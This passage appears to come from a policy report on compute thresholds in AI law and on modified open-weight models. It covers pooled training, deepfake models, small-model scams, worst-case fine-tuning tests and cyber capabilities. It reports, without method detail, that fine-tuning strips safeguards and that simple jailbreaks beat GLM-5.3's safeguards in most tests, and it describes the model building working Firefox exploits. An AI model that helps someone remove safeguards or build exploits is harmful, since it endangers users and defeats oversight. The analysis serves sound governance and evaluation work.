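Covenant-72B, released in March 2026, is much larger, with 72 billion parameters. Lidin and colleagues, most of them at the start-up Covenant AI, trained it on 1.1 trillion tokens. That comes to about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly five times the EU's threshold for general-purpose models.

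Again anyone could join, but each participant was expected to supply at least eight B200 data-centre chips. A server with eight of them costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, so the project pooled small clusters rather than home computers. At least 70 participants contributed over the whole run, with about 17 active at any one time. They trained separately for 20 minutes, spent about 70 seconds exchanging compressed updates, and repeated this thousands of times. The training took an estimated 81 days of running time, based on the length of the rounds and the amount of text in each.

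The table shows how long each project would need to reach the legal thresholds at the same rate.

| | Pluralis-8B | Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Running time | 40 days | About 81 days |
| Time to reach 10^23 FLOP | 5 months | 17 days |
| Time to reach 10^25 FLOP | 42 years | 4.7 years |
| Time to reach 10^26 FLOP | 425 years | 47 years |

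Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Meta's Llama 2 70B, which had trained on nearly twice as much text, scored 65.6% but did better on several other tests. Llama 2 came out in 2023, so the largest of these pooled runs produced a model roughly as good as one that people could download for free more than two years earlier.

It was still a big improvement on previous attempts. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1, from 2024, has 10 billion parameters and scored 32.7% on MMLU, where guessing would score 25%. Up to 14 invited participants supplied 112 H100s, and training took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. The participants exchanged updates every 38 minutes, and each exchange took about eight minutes.

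Prime Intellect made INTELLECT-2 by using pooled machines for reinforcement learning on an existing 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. Reinforcement learning suits slow connections better than pretraining does, because most of the work is generating attempts at problems, which each machine can do alone. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) cites tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from, though the pooling may not have been the cause. Prime Intellect trained its successor, INTELLECT-3, in a conventional data centre.

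### Could pooled training catch up?

In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest pooled training runs used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest frontier runs. But the compute used in pooled runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold at the frontier. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year and close in about five and a half years.

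Epoch AI doubts that they will. Fast growth is easier from a tiny base, and the supply of volunteers is limited. The largest volunteer computing project so far, Folding@home, simulated proteins on people's home computers. It peaked at 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP per second, which over 100 days would come to about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the EU's systemic-risk threshold. Protein simulation, however, is far easier to divide among computers than training. The Bitcoin network, whose equipment is worth about $30 billion, suggests that projects that pay people to take part could grow much larger.

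Epoch AI concludes from these comparisons that pooled runs could grow by a factor of 50 to 5,000, and that their fast growth might last another three to six years. That period looks too long, since at twentyfold growth a year even a 5,000-fold increase would take less than three years. Covenant-72B also falls within the range of 6 × 10^22 to 6 × 10^23 FLOP that Epoch AI had given for the largest runs of 2025, so it is not evidence that the trend has continued. Meanwhile, the companies are still building, and Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported in November 2026 that compute capacity had grown 2.6 times in a year.

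Pluralis-8B had more volunteers than it had room for. Of the 612 applicants, counted by internet address, 404 never got in, nearly always because the run was full. But adding machines doesn't necessarily speed up training. Pluralis chose not to enlarge the group of machines that was slowing down the run, because more copies of the same layers would have drifted further apart.

Projects can attract more hardware by paying participants, as Covenant-72B did with cryptocurrency through a network called Bittensor. A program tested whether each participant's update improved the model on a sample of text, and it lowered the score of anyone who seemed to have copied another participant's work. Payment helps with the free-rider problem because people no longer have to value the finished model to contribute. But it also makes them more like suppliers than hobbyists, and it depends on someone continuing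 to buy the currency they earn.

Pluralis proposes shared ownership instead. Each machine holds only part of the model, so no participant ever has all the weights, and the company is developing methods to stop anyone from collecting them. Contributors could then charge for the model's use and divide the income. If this worked, the model wouldn't be open-weight, so hobbyists couldn't download it and modify it at home.

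Money for pooled training may be better spent on renting ordinary data centres. Kryś and colleagues estimate that the best-known start-ups in this field had raised about $145 million by mid-2025. At the optimistic rental price given earlier, that would pay for two training runs of 10^26 FLOP. Pooling makes economic sense mainly when the chips would otherwise sit idle. Large companies can also adopt any pooling technique that works, and they already train some models across several of their own sites.

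Pooled training would matter most if companies stopped releasing weights, because hobbyists could still use it to make new base models. On present evidence, though, these models would be years behind the frontier instead of months.

### Harder to notice

Hyperdimensional's essay *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, written after California's governor vetoed an earlier AI bill in 2024, argued that training spread over many places would undermine compute thresholds. All the compute used in a run still counts towards a threshold, wherever the chips are, but a regulator has to know that the run is happening. Many proposals for monitoring AI assume that large runs take place in a few large data centres whose owners can report them. Dispersed training weakens that assumption, which Epoch AI and Kryś and colleagues both consider a problem for governance.

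For now, secret training on pooled hardware is mostly a problem with companies or governments that have many chips of their own, because a project that depends on volunteers has to advertise for them. Pluralis, for example, showed its run's progress on a public website, along with the number and location of the machines taking part.

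## Harms that need little computing power

Training-compute thresholds target models near the frontier, which might help someone make a biological weapon or break into well-defended computers. Many other harms require far less capability. Someone with a small model and a home computer can already make a sexual image of a real person or imitate a relative's voice. The main question about these harms is how much people use the ability, while for weapons and serious hacking it is how close an open-weight model can get to the capability required, with or without further training.

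### Image models of real people

Deepfakes are realistic fake images or recordings of identifiable people. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted downloadable models made to produce such images. It began with models that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a site for sharing image models. By the end of 2024, 34,439 models had this tag, and people had downloaded them 14.9 million times in about two years. Four in five of these models were LoRA files.

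According to uploaders' descriptions and online tutorials, making one can take as few as 20 photographs, a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory and 15 minutes of training. At 10^14 FLOP per second, 15 minutes of training uses 9 × 10^16 FLOP, about a millionth of the EU's lowest threshold. Hawkins and colleagues relied on these accounts and, for ethical reasons, generated no images themselves.

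They then examined 15,349 variants of the Stable Diffusion and Flux image generators on Civitai and Hugging Face. Judging by names and descriptions, they classed 2,083 as models of real people, and 96% of those depicted women. The hundred most popular celebrity models mostly depicted actresses or musicians, but another model depicted someone with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. By December 2024, 44% of new Flux LoRA files on Civitai were of real people.

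The number of models used to make sexual images is harder to determine. About 15% of the celebrity models were tagged "sexy" and only 0.2% were tagged "nude". But Civitai prohibited sexual images of real people while allowing models that could produce them, so uploaders had a reason to avoid explicit labels. Hugging Face required the consent of the person depicted, but the researchers still found nearly 200 such models there.

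Most of the uploaders seem to have been hobbyists. The celebrity models came from 2,804 accounts, nearly half of which had uploaded only one model, while a single account had uploaded 975. Tips from other users came to roughly $1,500 in total, so money can't have motivated many of them. As elsewhere, free revealing means that one person trains a model and thousands of others can use it without any skill.

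The figures leave out models that people share privately, and they don't measure how many images people made or how many women were harmed. But they show that a compute rule can't single out this activity. The student who trained a model on pictures of hanboks used the same kind of technique as someone making a model of a classmate, and probably a similar amount of computation. The EU's ban on "nudification" apps, which has applied since December 2026, instead depends on what the software does.

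### Scams and disinformation on cheap hardware

Puri (2026), a researcher at the think tank RAND, estimated in *Small models, big threats* how much computing power other kinds of abuse would need. Puri took past cases of disinformation, email fraud, voice cloning and deepfakes, worked out how many posts, emails, images or seconds of speech a model would have to generate to repeat each one, and then measured the computation for each item on a V100, an old NVIDIA data-centre chip, using models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. Some details, such as the length of a post, were uncertain, so Puri simulated many combinations and reported a range.

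For every campaign, a single V100 or an Apple M2 Ultra, a desktop computer chip, could provide enough computing power for a large part of the estimated range. The United States did not restrict exports of either chip. Ten V100s, which Puri says anyone could buy on eBay for thousands of dollars, would exceed the highest estimate for any campaign.

A rough calculation supports this. One of the cases was an automated campaign of 50,000 to 100,000 posts about Brexit. Generating 100,000 posts of 50 tokens each with a 30-billion-parameter model takes about 3 × 10^17 FLOP. One gaming card could do that in 50 minutes at the speed assumed for training, or in several hours at the lower efficiency typical of generating text.

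So computing power does not hold such campaigns back. The simulation does not show whether they would succeed, because it has no spam filters, no moderators deleting fake accounts and no victims who might become suspicious. It also assumes that small models write well enough, which Puri accepts is not fully proven. The Brexit campaign took place years before anyone could download a capable language model. That makes it a realistic guide to scale, but it also means that people could run such a campaign without AI. A model mostly adds cheaper labour and more convincing text.

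Puri cites research by Hackenburg and colleagues in which open-weight models with only 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group, and about as persuasive as many larger models. In two other studies, people recognised fake faces and fake voices only about 60% of the time.

Lowering the thresholds wouldn't help, because a limit strict enough to stop the fraud would also stop medical research. Puri measured several ordinary uses of AI, including predicting protein structures and transcribing customer service calls, and each needed more computation than any of the campaigns.

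### Worst-case tests of gpt-oss

More serious harms depend on what a model can do at its most capable. Fine-tuning can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, so testing only the released version can badly underestimate what people will get the model to do.

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how they fine-tuned the larger version, with about 120 billion parameters, to do as well as possible at biology and hacking. They wanted to estimate what an expert team could do if it had a computing budget of at least $1 million but could not have trained such a model from scratch. Few hobbyists have anything like those resources, so the results should be close to an upper limit on what a hobbyist could have done with this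 model at the time.

OpenAI's standard was its "High" capability level, which a model reaches in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The company had already judged that o3, its closed reasoning model, was below that level.

In biology, the fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's tests and did worse on the others. On outside tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 and scored 3 to 5 points more than the open-weight DeepSeek-R1 with web access. Some of the improvement came from answering questions that the released version refused. The model still did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even though the researchers had trained it specifically for this.

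Fine-tuning barely improved gpt-oss at hacking. The gain on professional-level puzzles was within the margin of error. No version of the model completed a simulated network attack without hints, and neither did o3. Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would need 367 attempts at each puzzle to solve three-quarters of them. Most of its failures had little to do with security knowledge. It managed time badly, misused its tools and abandoned promising approaches too early. OpenAI had already given gpt-oss extensive general training on long tasks, so extra practice at hacking had little left to improve. Similarly, in the mathematics experiments, low-compute fine-tuning mostly strengthened what the base model could already do.

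OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High capability in either field. The company also found that, on most of the biology tests, at least one other open-weight model already scored about as well as gpt-oss.

OpenAI had an interest in this result because it wanted to release the model, but SecureBio's involvement makes the biology findings more credible. The researchers say they may have missed some of the model's potential because their training data was limited, their scaffolds were simple, and they didn't try further pretraining on the biology documents that OpenAI had removed.

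The bigger problem is that the result is now more than a year old. OpenAI already treated ChatGPT Agent, a closed system released in July 2025, as having High capability in biology. Since open-weight models trail closed ones by months, someone who repeated the exercise in late 2026 would start from a much stronger base model. Wallace and colleagues themselves warned that even small open models might reach the High level if progress continued.

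### Small models trained on proteins

Some biological risks come from protein language models rather than chatbots. These models learn from protein sequences instead of ordinary text, and can predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. They are useful in medicine, small, and usually open-weight.

The newest evidence on how easily people could misuse protein language models comes from *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026). The team, which included researchers from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the University of Oxford, pretrained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. For some models, they used a common safeguard and left viral proteins out of the training data. This made the larger models noticeably worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins,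 but hardly any worse with other proteins.

Fine-tuning then restored almost all of the lost performance. The most expensive case took 14 to 24 × 10^18 FLOP, or $47 to $79 of H100 time. One gaming card could perform even the larger number of operations in under three days.

These models fall far below compute thresholds. Pretraining the largest one on about 315 billion tokens took an estimated 5.7 × 10^21 FLOP by the 6ND rule, about an eighteenth of the EU's lowest threshold. This estimate excludes any later modification.

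However, the team measured predictions about proteins, and making a virus takes far more than such predictions. Anyone repeating the work would also need suitable data and some skill in machine learning. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reported that evaluators had no shared way to assess the dangers of such models, and introduced a set of tests that covers malicious fine-tuning. Even good tests fall short of an estimate of real-world risk. Turner (2026), in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, draws on about 15 years in and around biodefence to ask how far short they fall.

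### Hacking with open-weight models in 2026

Hacking requires no laboratory, and open-weight models have become much better at it since gpt-oss. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed models in cyber capabilities and about four months behind overall. The strongest was GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August.

Government testers got broadly similar results for the model's predecessor, GLM-5.2. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In one test, a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier, though no staff were defending the network. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI)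 judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but significantly weaker than the best closed American models.

Epoch AI also tested GLM-5.3 against real software. Developers often publish the code for a security fix before the update reaches users, so attackers can learn about the flaw while most people are still exposed to it. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 produced a working attack on each of six consecutive versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each. An attacker could have stolen files and saved passwords from a user who merely visited the attacker's page. None of the companies hosting the model blocked the work.

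The $1,000 is the cost of repeating the attack once everything was in place. The whole Firefox project, including the test environment and early trials, cost more than $100,000. The researchers spent about the same on Google's Chrome browser without success. They also reported a previously unknown flaw to Firefox's maker, Mozilla, which fixed it.

Anthropic reported that its closed model Mythos Preview had done something similar months earlier, building 8 working attacks from 18 Firefox fixes. The tasks differed, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but they fit the pattern of open-weight models trailing closed ones by months.

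GLM-5.3 could do this as released, without fine-tuning, so the danger came from a company's base model and not from hobbyists' improvements. Its safeguards were also weak. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past them in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, using simple techniques that failed against Claude. They work for Anthropic, which sells Claude and competes with Z.ai, but their finding is consistent with Epoch AI's experience.

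Attackers are already using such tools. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) mentions an automated attack on Taiwan's government in which the attackers used open-source AI agents, according to researchers at the security company Dream. It is unclear how much the agents added to what the attackers could have done without them.

### Marginal risk

The debate over open weights centres on that uncertainty. Marginal risk is the harm a model adds beyond the harm people could already do with existing tools, including other models.

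One reason to think it is small is that a model rarely supplies everything an attacker needs. Most people have no wish to hurt anyone, and those who do may lack skill, money or materials. Puri notes that someone who used a model to design a virus would still need a laboratory to make it. A new model may also add little to what people can already do with existing tools. People made fake sexual images with Photoshop long before they could train an image model, and when OpenAI released gpt-oss, people could already download models that did about as well on most of the biology tests.

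Getting materials is a serious obstacle to biological harm, a minor one to hacking and hardly one at all to deepfakes. Lack of skill is also an obstacle, but models themselves reduce it. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that no single task holds back most cybercrime, but that AI agents running privately could transform it by helping with many tasks at once.

The main counterargument is that even a small chance of success per person can add up to a substantial risk when many people try. The formula for a model's chance of solving a problem within many attempts applies equally to many people who each try once. Suppose that one in a million of Hugging Face's 13 million users, or 13 people, wanted to cause mass casualties. If each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of success without a new model, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 1.3%. If the model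 raised each person's chance to 1 in 100, that chance would rise to about 12%. The marginal risk is the difference, nearly 11 percentage points, even though each person would still almost certainly fail.

These values are only illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones. The formula also assumes that people succeed or fail independently. If all 13 would get stuck at the same laboratory step, having more people try would make little difference. But the example shows why it isn't enough to point out that a typical user is harmless or incompetent.

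Comparing each model with those already available creates another problem. If ten releases in a row each add 10% to the danger, every step looks small, but together they multiply the danger by 2.6. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend that developers also consider absolute risk. A developer also can't undo a release that turns out badly.

People who agree about the danger disagree about how to respond. A July 2026 Lawfare article called keeping dangerous models away from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and urged governments to put more effort into securing computer systems. AISI also wants better security, but sees the lag between closed and open models as valuable time to prepare. Anthropic's release of Mythos Preview provides some evidence for that view. The company at first gave the model only to selected defenders, who, according to Fasano and colleagues, found more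 than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before a comparable open-weight model appeared. A delay of a few months can therefore be useful even if everyone eventually gets the same ability. Delay is much less useful against deepfakes because the models that make them are already available.

### Defence and safety research

Open-weight models also help defenders. A hospital or bank can run one on its own computers without sending confidential data to an AI company. Open-weight models can also be cheaper. AISI estimated that a long run of its simulated network attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with the closed models in the comparison.

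Z.ai says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, according to Axios. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. The Firefox experiment supports this criticism. The flaws were dangerous because fixes existed but users didn't have them yet.

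The case is stronger for safety research. Some of it, including part of the work of AISI's Model Transparency team, requires access to a model's weights. Researchers with the weights can examine the calculations inside a model as it produces an answer, whereas a customer of a closed model usually sees only its text output. Researchers can also check whether a safeguard survives fine-tuning without relying on the developer's word.

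## How threshold laws treat modified models, and whether thresholds still work

When a hobbyist fine-tunes away a model's safeguards, the developer's safety tests no longer describe the modified model. Laws based on training compute must specify whether the hobbyist then takes on any duties. None of the laws or proposals below imposes duties on an ordinary hobbyist, but the reasons differ.

The same example can show how each threshold law treats modified models. A hobbyist downloads the 8-billion-parameter model from the earlier calculations, which took 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP to pretrain. Fine-tuning it on 10 million tokens takes 4.8 × 10^17 FLOP, or 80 minutes on one gaming card. The hobbyist then uploads the result to Hugging Face.

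### The EU's one-third rule

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, who can be an individual or a company. The base model in the example exceeds the EU's guideline of 10^23 FLOP, so it almost certainly counts as general-purpose. But the Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies such a model becomes a provider.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) fill this gap. Modifiers become providers only if they significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Because that is hard to judge, the Commission uses compute as an indicator. The modifier counts as a provider if

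C_mod > C_base / 3

C_mod is the compute used for the modification, and C_base is the compute used to train the original model. In the example, a third of C_base is 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP, which is 500,000 times the compute the hobbyist used. That much compute would take one gaming card about 76 years, or cost about $170,000 at the rental price given earlier.

Training compute is roughly 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Fine-tuning doesn't change N, so N cancels out and the rule becomes D_mod > D_base / 3. To become a provider, a modifier has to train on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did, which here means more than 5 trillion. The Commission chose a relative threshold so that the rule would treat small and large models equally.

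Some developers don't publish their training compute. A modifier who can't find or estimate the figure uses a fallback threshold of a third of 10^25 FLOP for base models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for other base models. In the example, the fallback would be 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which is about a seventh of the threshold based on the model's actual training compute but still more than nearly all hobbyists can reach.

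The Commission reasons that a modification this large can be expected to change the model significantly. That may be true, but smaller modifications can do so too. VibeThinker-1.5B's large gains in mathematics took less than half the compute of the stricter fallback threshold. Removing a model's refusals takes far less compute and can matter more for safety.

The European Commission could still treat a modifier below the threshold as a provider, because its guidelines call the figure indicative and require a case-by-case assessment. This seems unlikely, since the Commission's FAQ says modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", and the guidelines note that few modifications currently reach the threshold.

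The rule also seems to count each modifier's compute separately. If four people in turn each add a tenth of the original compute, the final model has had 40% more training compute, but none of them has passed the one-third threshold. The longest chains of modified models on Hugging Face have many more than four steps, although most of the steps probably used very little compute.

### Which computation counts

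An annex to the guidelines explains how to add up a model's total for the systemic-risk threshold. Several details affect the methods hobbyists use:

- All operations count equally, whatever their precision. Training in 8-bit arithmetic is faster but doesn't reduce the total.
- If someone generates training data with a model and keeps the data private, the computation counts, including for discarded answers. Someone who generates 100 answers and trains on the best 10 has to count all 100.
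- Computation used to generate publicly accessible data doesn't count. Free revealing can therefore lower a model's official total.
- In distillation, the compute used to train the teacher model doesn't count.
- A model built from existing weights inherits the compute that went into them, whether its maker merged several models or used one as a starting point.

It is unclear how the one-third rule applies to merged models. Merging two models takes minutes on a home computer, so on a natural reading of the rule, the person who does it has used almost no compute. But if the second model's training counted as part of the modification, a hobbyist could become a provider just by merging two models. The natural reading fits the rule's purpose better, since the Commission wanted to identify modifications that use enough compute to change a model greatly.

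### What a hobbyist would owe as a provider

Even someone who used more than a third of the original compute might have no duties, because the Act covers only models supplied "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not they are free. Someone who gives away a model as a hobby probably falls outside that description. It is less clear whether the two freelancers Kang and colleagues interviewed, who built image models for paying clients, would too.

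A modifier whom the Act covers has to document only the modification. The Act also exempts qualifying providers of open-source models from writing technical documentation for regulators, preparing information for companies that build on the model and, if they are based outside the EU, appointing a representative there. They must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data.

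The exemption requires a licence that lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the model. A licence that bans commercial use or requires large companies to ask permission does not qualify. Charging for access to the model, or hosting it only on a site funded by advertising, also ends the exemption. Hobbyists often choose a licence without much thought, so one who adds "non-commercial use only" to be cautious could lose the exemption.

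None of these exemptions applies to models with systemic risk. If someone modifies such a model enough to become its provider, the Commission presumes that the new version poses systemic risk too. The modifier then has to notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

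The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, mainly to postpone its rules for high-risk uses. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's summary from the end of that month, still gives 10^23 FLOP as the threshold for general-purpose models. The Commission gained the power to fine providers of these models on 2 August. Until then, the Commission's AI Office had relied mainly on technical discussions with companies, and it expected to hold more of them, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

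### California and New York

California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). That total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material modification by the developer.

On the most natural reading, the law's duties don't apply to a hobbyist who fine-tunes a frontier model. They apply to a "frontier developer", which the law defines as someone who trains a frontier model for which "the person has used, or intends to use" computing power above the threshold. Suppose a company publishes the weights of a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and a hobbyist fine-tunes it for an hour. The new version's total is above the threshold because it includes the original run. But on this reading, the compute the company used doesn't count as the hobbyist's, so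 the hobbyist isn't a frontier developer.

Law firms are more cautious about companies that fine-tune frontier models. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) advises these companies to check whether New York's law covers them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) lists people who are not frontier developers, including those who only use, host or build applications on other people's models, but the list doesn't include those who fine-tune them.

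If only a developer's own compute counts, two companies can produce a frontier model without either becoming a frontier developer. One could train a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and publish it, and the other could train it further with 2 × 10^25. The total is above 10^26 FLOP, but neither company has used that much.

The heaviest duties in California apply only to "large" frontier developers, those whose annual revenue, including their affiliates' revenue, exceeds $500 million. They have to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. According to a California State Assembly analysis, developers who meet only the compute test have to publish a more basic report on each model. They also have to report critical safety incidents.

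The base model in the example was trained with about 1/140 of the compute in California's threshold, so its developer has no duties under the law for it either. Much larger models such as Kimi K2.5 also fall below the threshold. The legislature acknowledged in the law's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

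New York's RAISE Act was originally written to cover models made by distilling a frontier model as well, if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. The original bill, published by the New York State Senate, defined distillation broadly enough to include training on a larger model's answers, which is what the s1 project did with Gemini. But s1's final training run cost about $12, so even this clause was aimed at companies.

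In March 2026, Governor Hochul signed amendments that removed the distillation clause from New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The final act takes its definitions of frontier models and developers almost word for word from California law and exempts academic research at New York's accredited universities. It takes effect in January 2027.

New York defines a "person" to include a group of people acting in concert, so volunteers who pooled their computers for one training run could count as a single developer. At Covenant-72B's pace, though, they would need decades to reach 10^26 FLOP. Covenant-72B did pass the EU's lower threshold, and under the Commission's guidelines the provider of a jointly developed model is usually whoever coordinates the work.

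### Three proposals that draw the line elsewhere

California's legislature had passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. The California State Assembly's analysis describes a version in which using at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP to fine-tune a covered model would create a new covered model, and whoever fine-tuned it would take on duties. Fine-tuning with less compute would create a "covered model derivative", and the original developer would have to take reasonable care that derivatives didn't enable catastrophic harm.

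SB 1047 thus gave the hobbyist no duties but left the original developer responsible for the hobbyist's model. Critics feared that this would discourage companies from publishing weights, because no developer can control what strangers do with them. In his veto message, Newsom objected that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered. A year later he signed SB 53, which also sets its compute threshold at 10^26 operations.

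In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated a draft federal law, the US House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). It again sets the threshold at 10^26 operations and adds that a frontier developer must have had more than $50 million in revenue the year before, so it excludes hobbyists on both counts. The draft also calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk when a model undergoes a "substantial modification", and it gives releasing the model's weights as an example. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft would block for three years state laws that specifically regulate AI model development.

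*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes the strictest limits. Countries would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and fine-tuning and other later training above 10^23 FLOP. The ban is meant to stop AI from becoming much more capable, whereas threshold laws mostly require companies to test and report.

The table shows how much compute a modifier could use under each rule before it applied to them.

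| Rule | Line for a modifier, in FLOP | Time on one gaming card |
|---|---|---|
| EU, base model's compute unknown, no systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^22 | 11 years |
| Scher and colleagues' proposed ban | 10^23 | 32 years |
| EU, the 8-billion-parameter example | 2.4 × 10^23 | 76 years |
| EU, base model's compute unknown, systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1,100 years |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | 3 × 10^25 | 9,500 years |
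| California, New York and the federal draft | 10^26 | 32,000 years |

Even a ban designed to halt AI progress would allow 200,000 times the compute used in the example's fine-tuning run. It would affect hobbyists mainly by limiting the supply of base models. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 each took more than 10^24 FLOP to train, so the ban would have prohibited them. Hobbyists would have had only weaker base models and those released before the ban.

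### Does this make thresholds useless?

That hobbyists fall below every line doesn't by itself show that the lines are in the wrong place. The argument that modified models defeat compute thresholds needs three claims to be true:

- A model can become more capable without using enough extra compute to count.
- The gain can bring it to the level of risk that the law is meant to address.
- The duties of the base model's developer don't already cover the modified version.

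There is plenty of evidence for gains that don't count. Pistillo and Villalobos, whose estimates of what extra inference can replace came up earlier, describe four techniques that could serve as legal loopholes. One is fine-tuning. Another is reusing an existing model to train a new one, for instance by distillation. Developers can also enlarge a trained model instead of training a bigger one from random weights, or spend more compute on inference. The laws treat these very differently:

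| Technique | EU | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Counts for the original developer, but makes others providers only above a third | Counts if the developer does it |
| Distillation | The teacher's training doesn't count | No specific rule, since New York dropped its clause |
| Enlarging a trained model | The original weights' compute counts | Counts towards the model's total, but probably not for a new developer |
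| Extra inference by users | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |

The EU has therefore largely closed the loophole for enlarged models, at least for the systemic-risk threshold. The loopholes for distillation and extra inference remain open. The one for inference may be unavoidable because, as Ord points out, the amount of inference differs from user to user.

The evidence that modified models reach dangerous levels of capability is weaker. OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning left gpt-oss below the company's "High" level in biology and hacking. The protein models only regained the ability to make predictions, and GLM-5.3 needed no modification to attack Firefox.

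These cases suggest that compute thresholds are more likely to miss a dangerous base model than a dangerous modification of a harmless one. When a hobbyist removes the refusals from a strong model trained below the threshold, the abilities this unlocks come from the developer's training. This is still a failure of the threshold, but it owes little to hobbyists' ingenuity.

### When the developer's duties reach the modified version

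Whether the developer's duties cover modified versions depends on how much compute was used to train the base model. Above 10^25 FLOP, the EU requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's life. The Commission defends the one-third rule by arguing that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how a larger modification would change those risks. This implies that the provider should foresee the effects of smaller modifications, including the removal of refusals, which anyone who publishes weights can expect within days.

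Exempting hobbyists makes sense when the base model is above that threshold, as Llama 3.1 405B is, because the developer can fine-tune the model for dangerous tasks before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and withhold the weights if the results are bad.

SB 53 works similarly for large frontier developers. It defines "deploying" a model to include making it available for others to modify, so a developer's assessment of catastrophic risk should take modifications into account. However, the developer writes its own plan and chooses its own tests, and the law sets no standard for how hard the developer should try to break its own safeguards.

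Below 10^25 FLOP, these duties ordinarily don't apply. Under EU law, the developer of the 8-billion-parameter model may need only a copyright policy and a summary of its training data, and the hobbyist who modifies it has no obligations. As a result, usually no one is required to check whether the modified model can do something dangerous.

The Commission can designate a model below the 10^25 threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It could designate a model like GLM-5.3 if its training compute turned out to be below the threshold, and the duties would apply even though its developer is in China. But designation takes effect only when the Commission informs the provider, and by then the weights may already be public. The Commission can also ask for a model to be recalled from the market, but a recall does little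 about copies on private disks.

### A first filter with a safety margin

Sara Hooker, then head of research at the AI company Cohere's lab, made the broadest case against thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly. Small models often beat much larger ones from a year or two before, and better data, fine-tuning and inference techniques raise capability without adding much to the FLOP count. She concluded that thresholds in their present form were "shortsighted" and likely to fail.

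Heim and Koessler accept most of these facts, but they want to use a threshold only as a first filter before testing. For that purpose, a threshold can be useful even if it predicts danger badly, just as an airport metal detector is useful even though most of its alarms come from harmless items such as keys.

Using a compute threshold to select models for closer review works well for large models that are harmless, because a company whose model crosses 10^25 FLOP can present evidence to the Commission and ask for an exception. It does less to address the complaint that some small models are dangerous, because a model below the threshold never gets that review. Almost all the errors that modified models cause are of this second kind.

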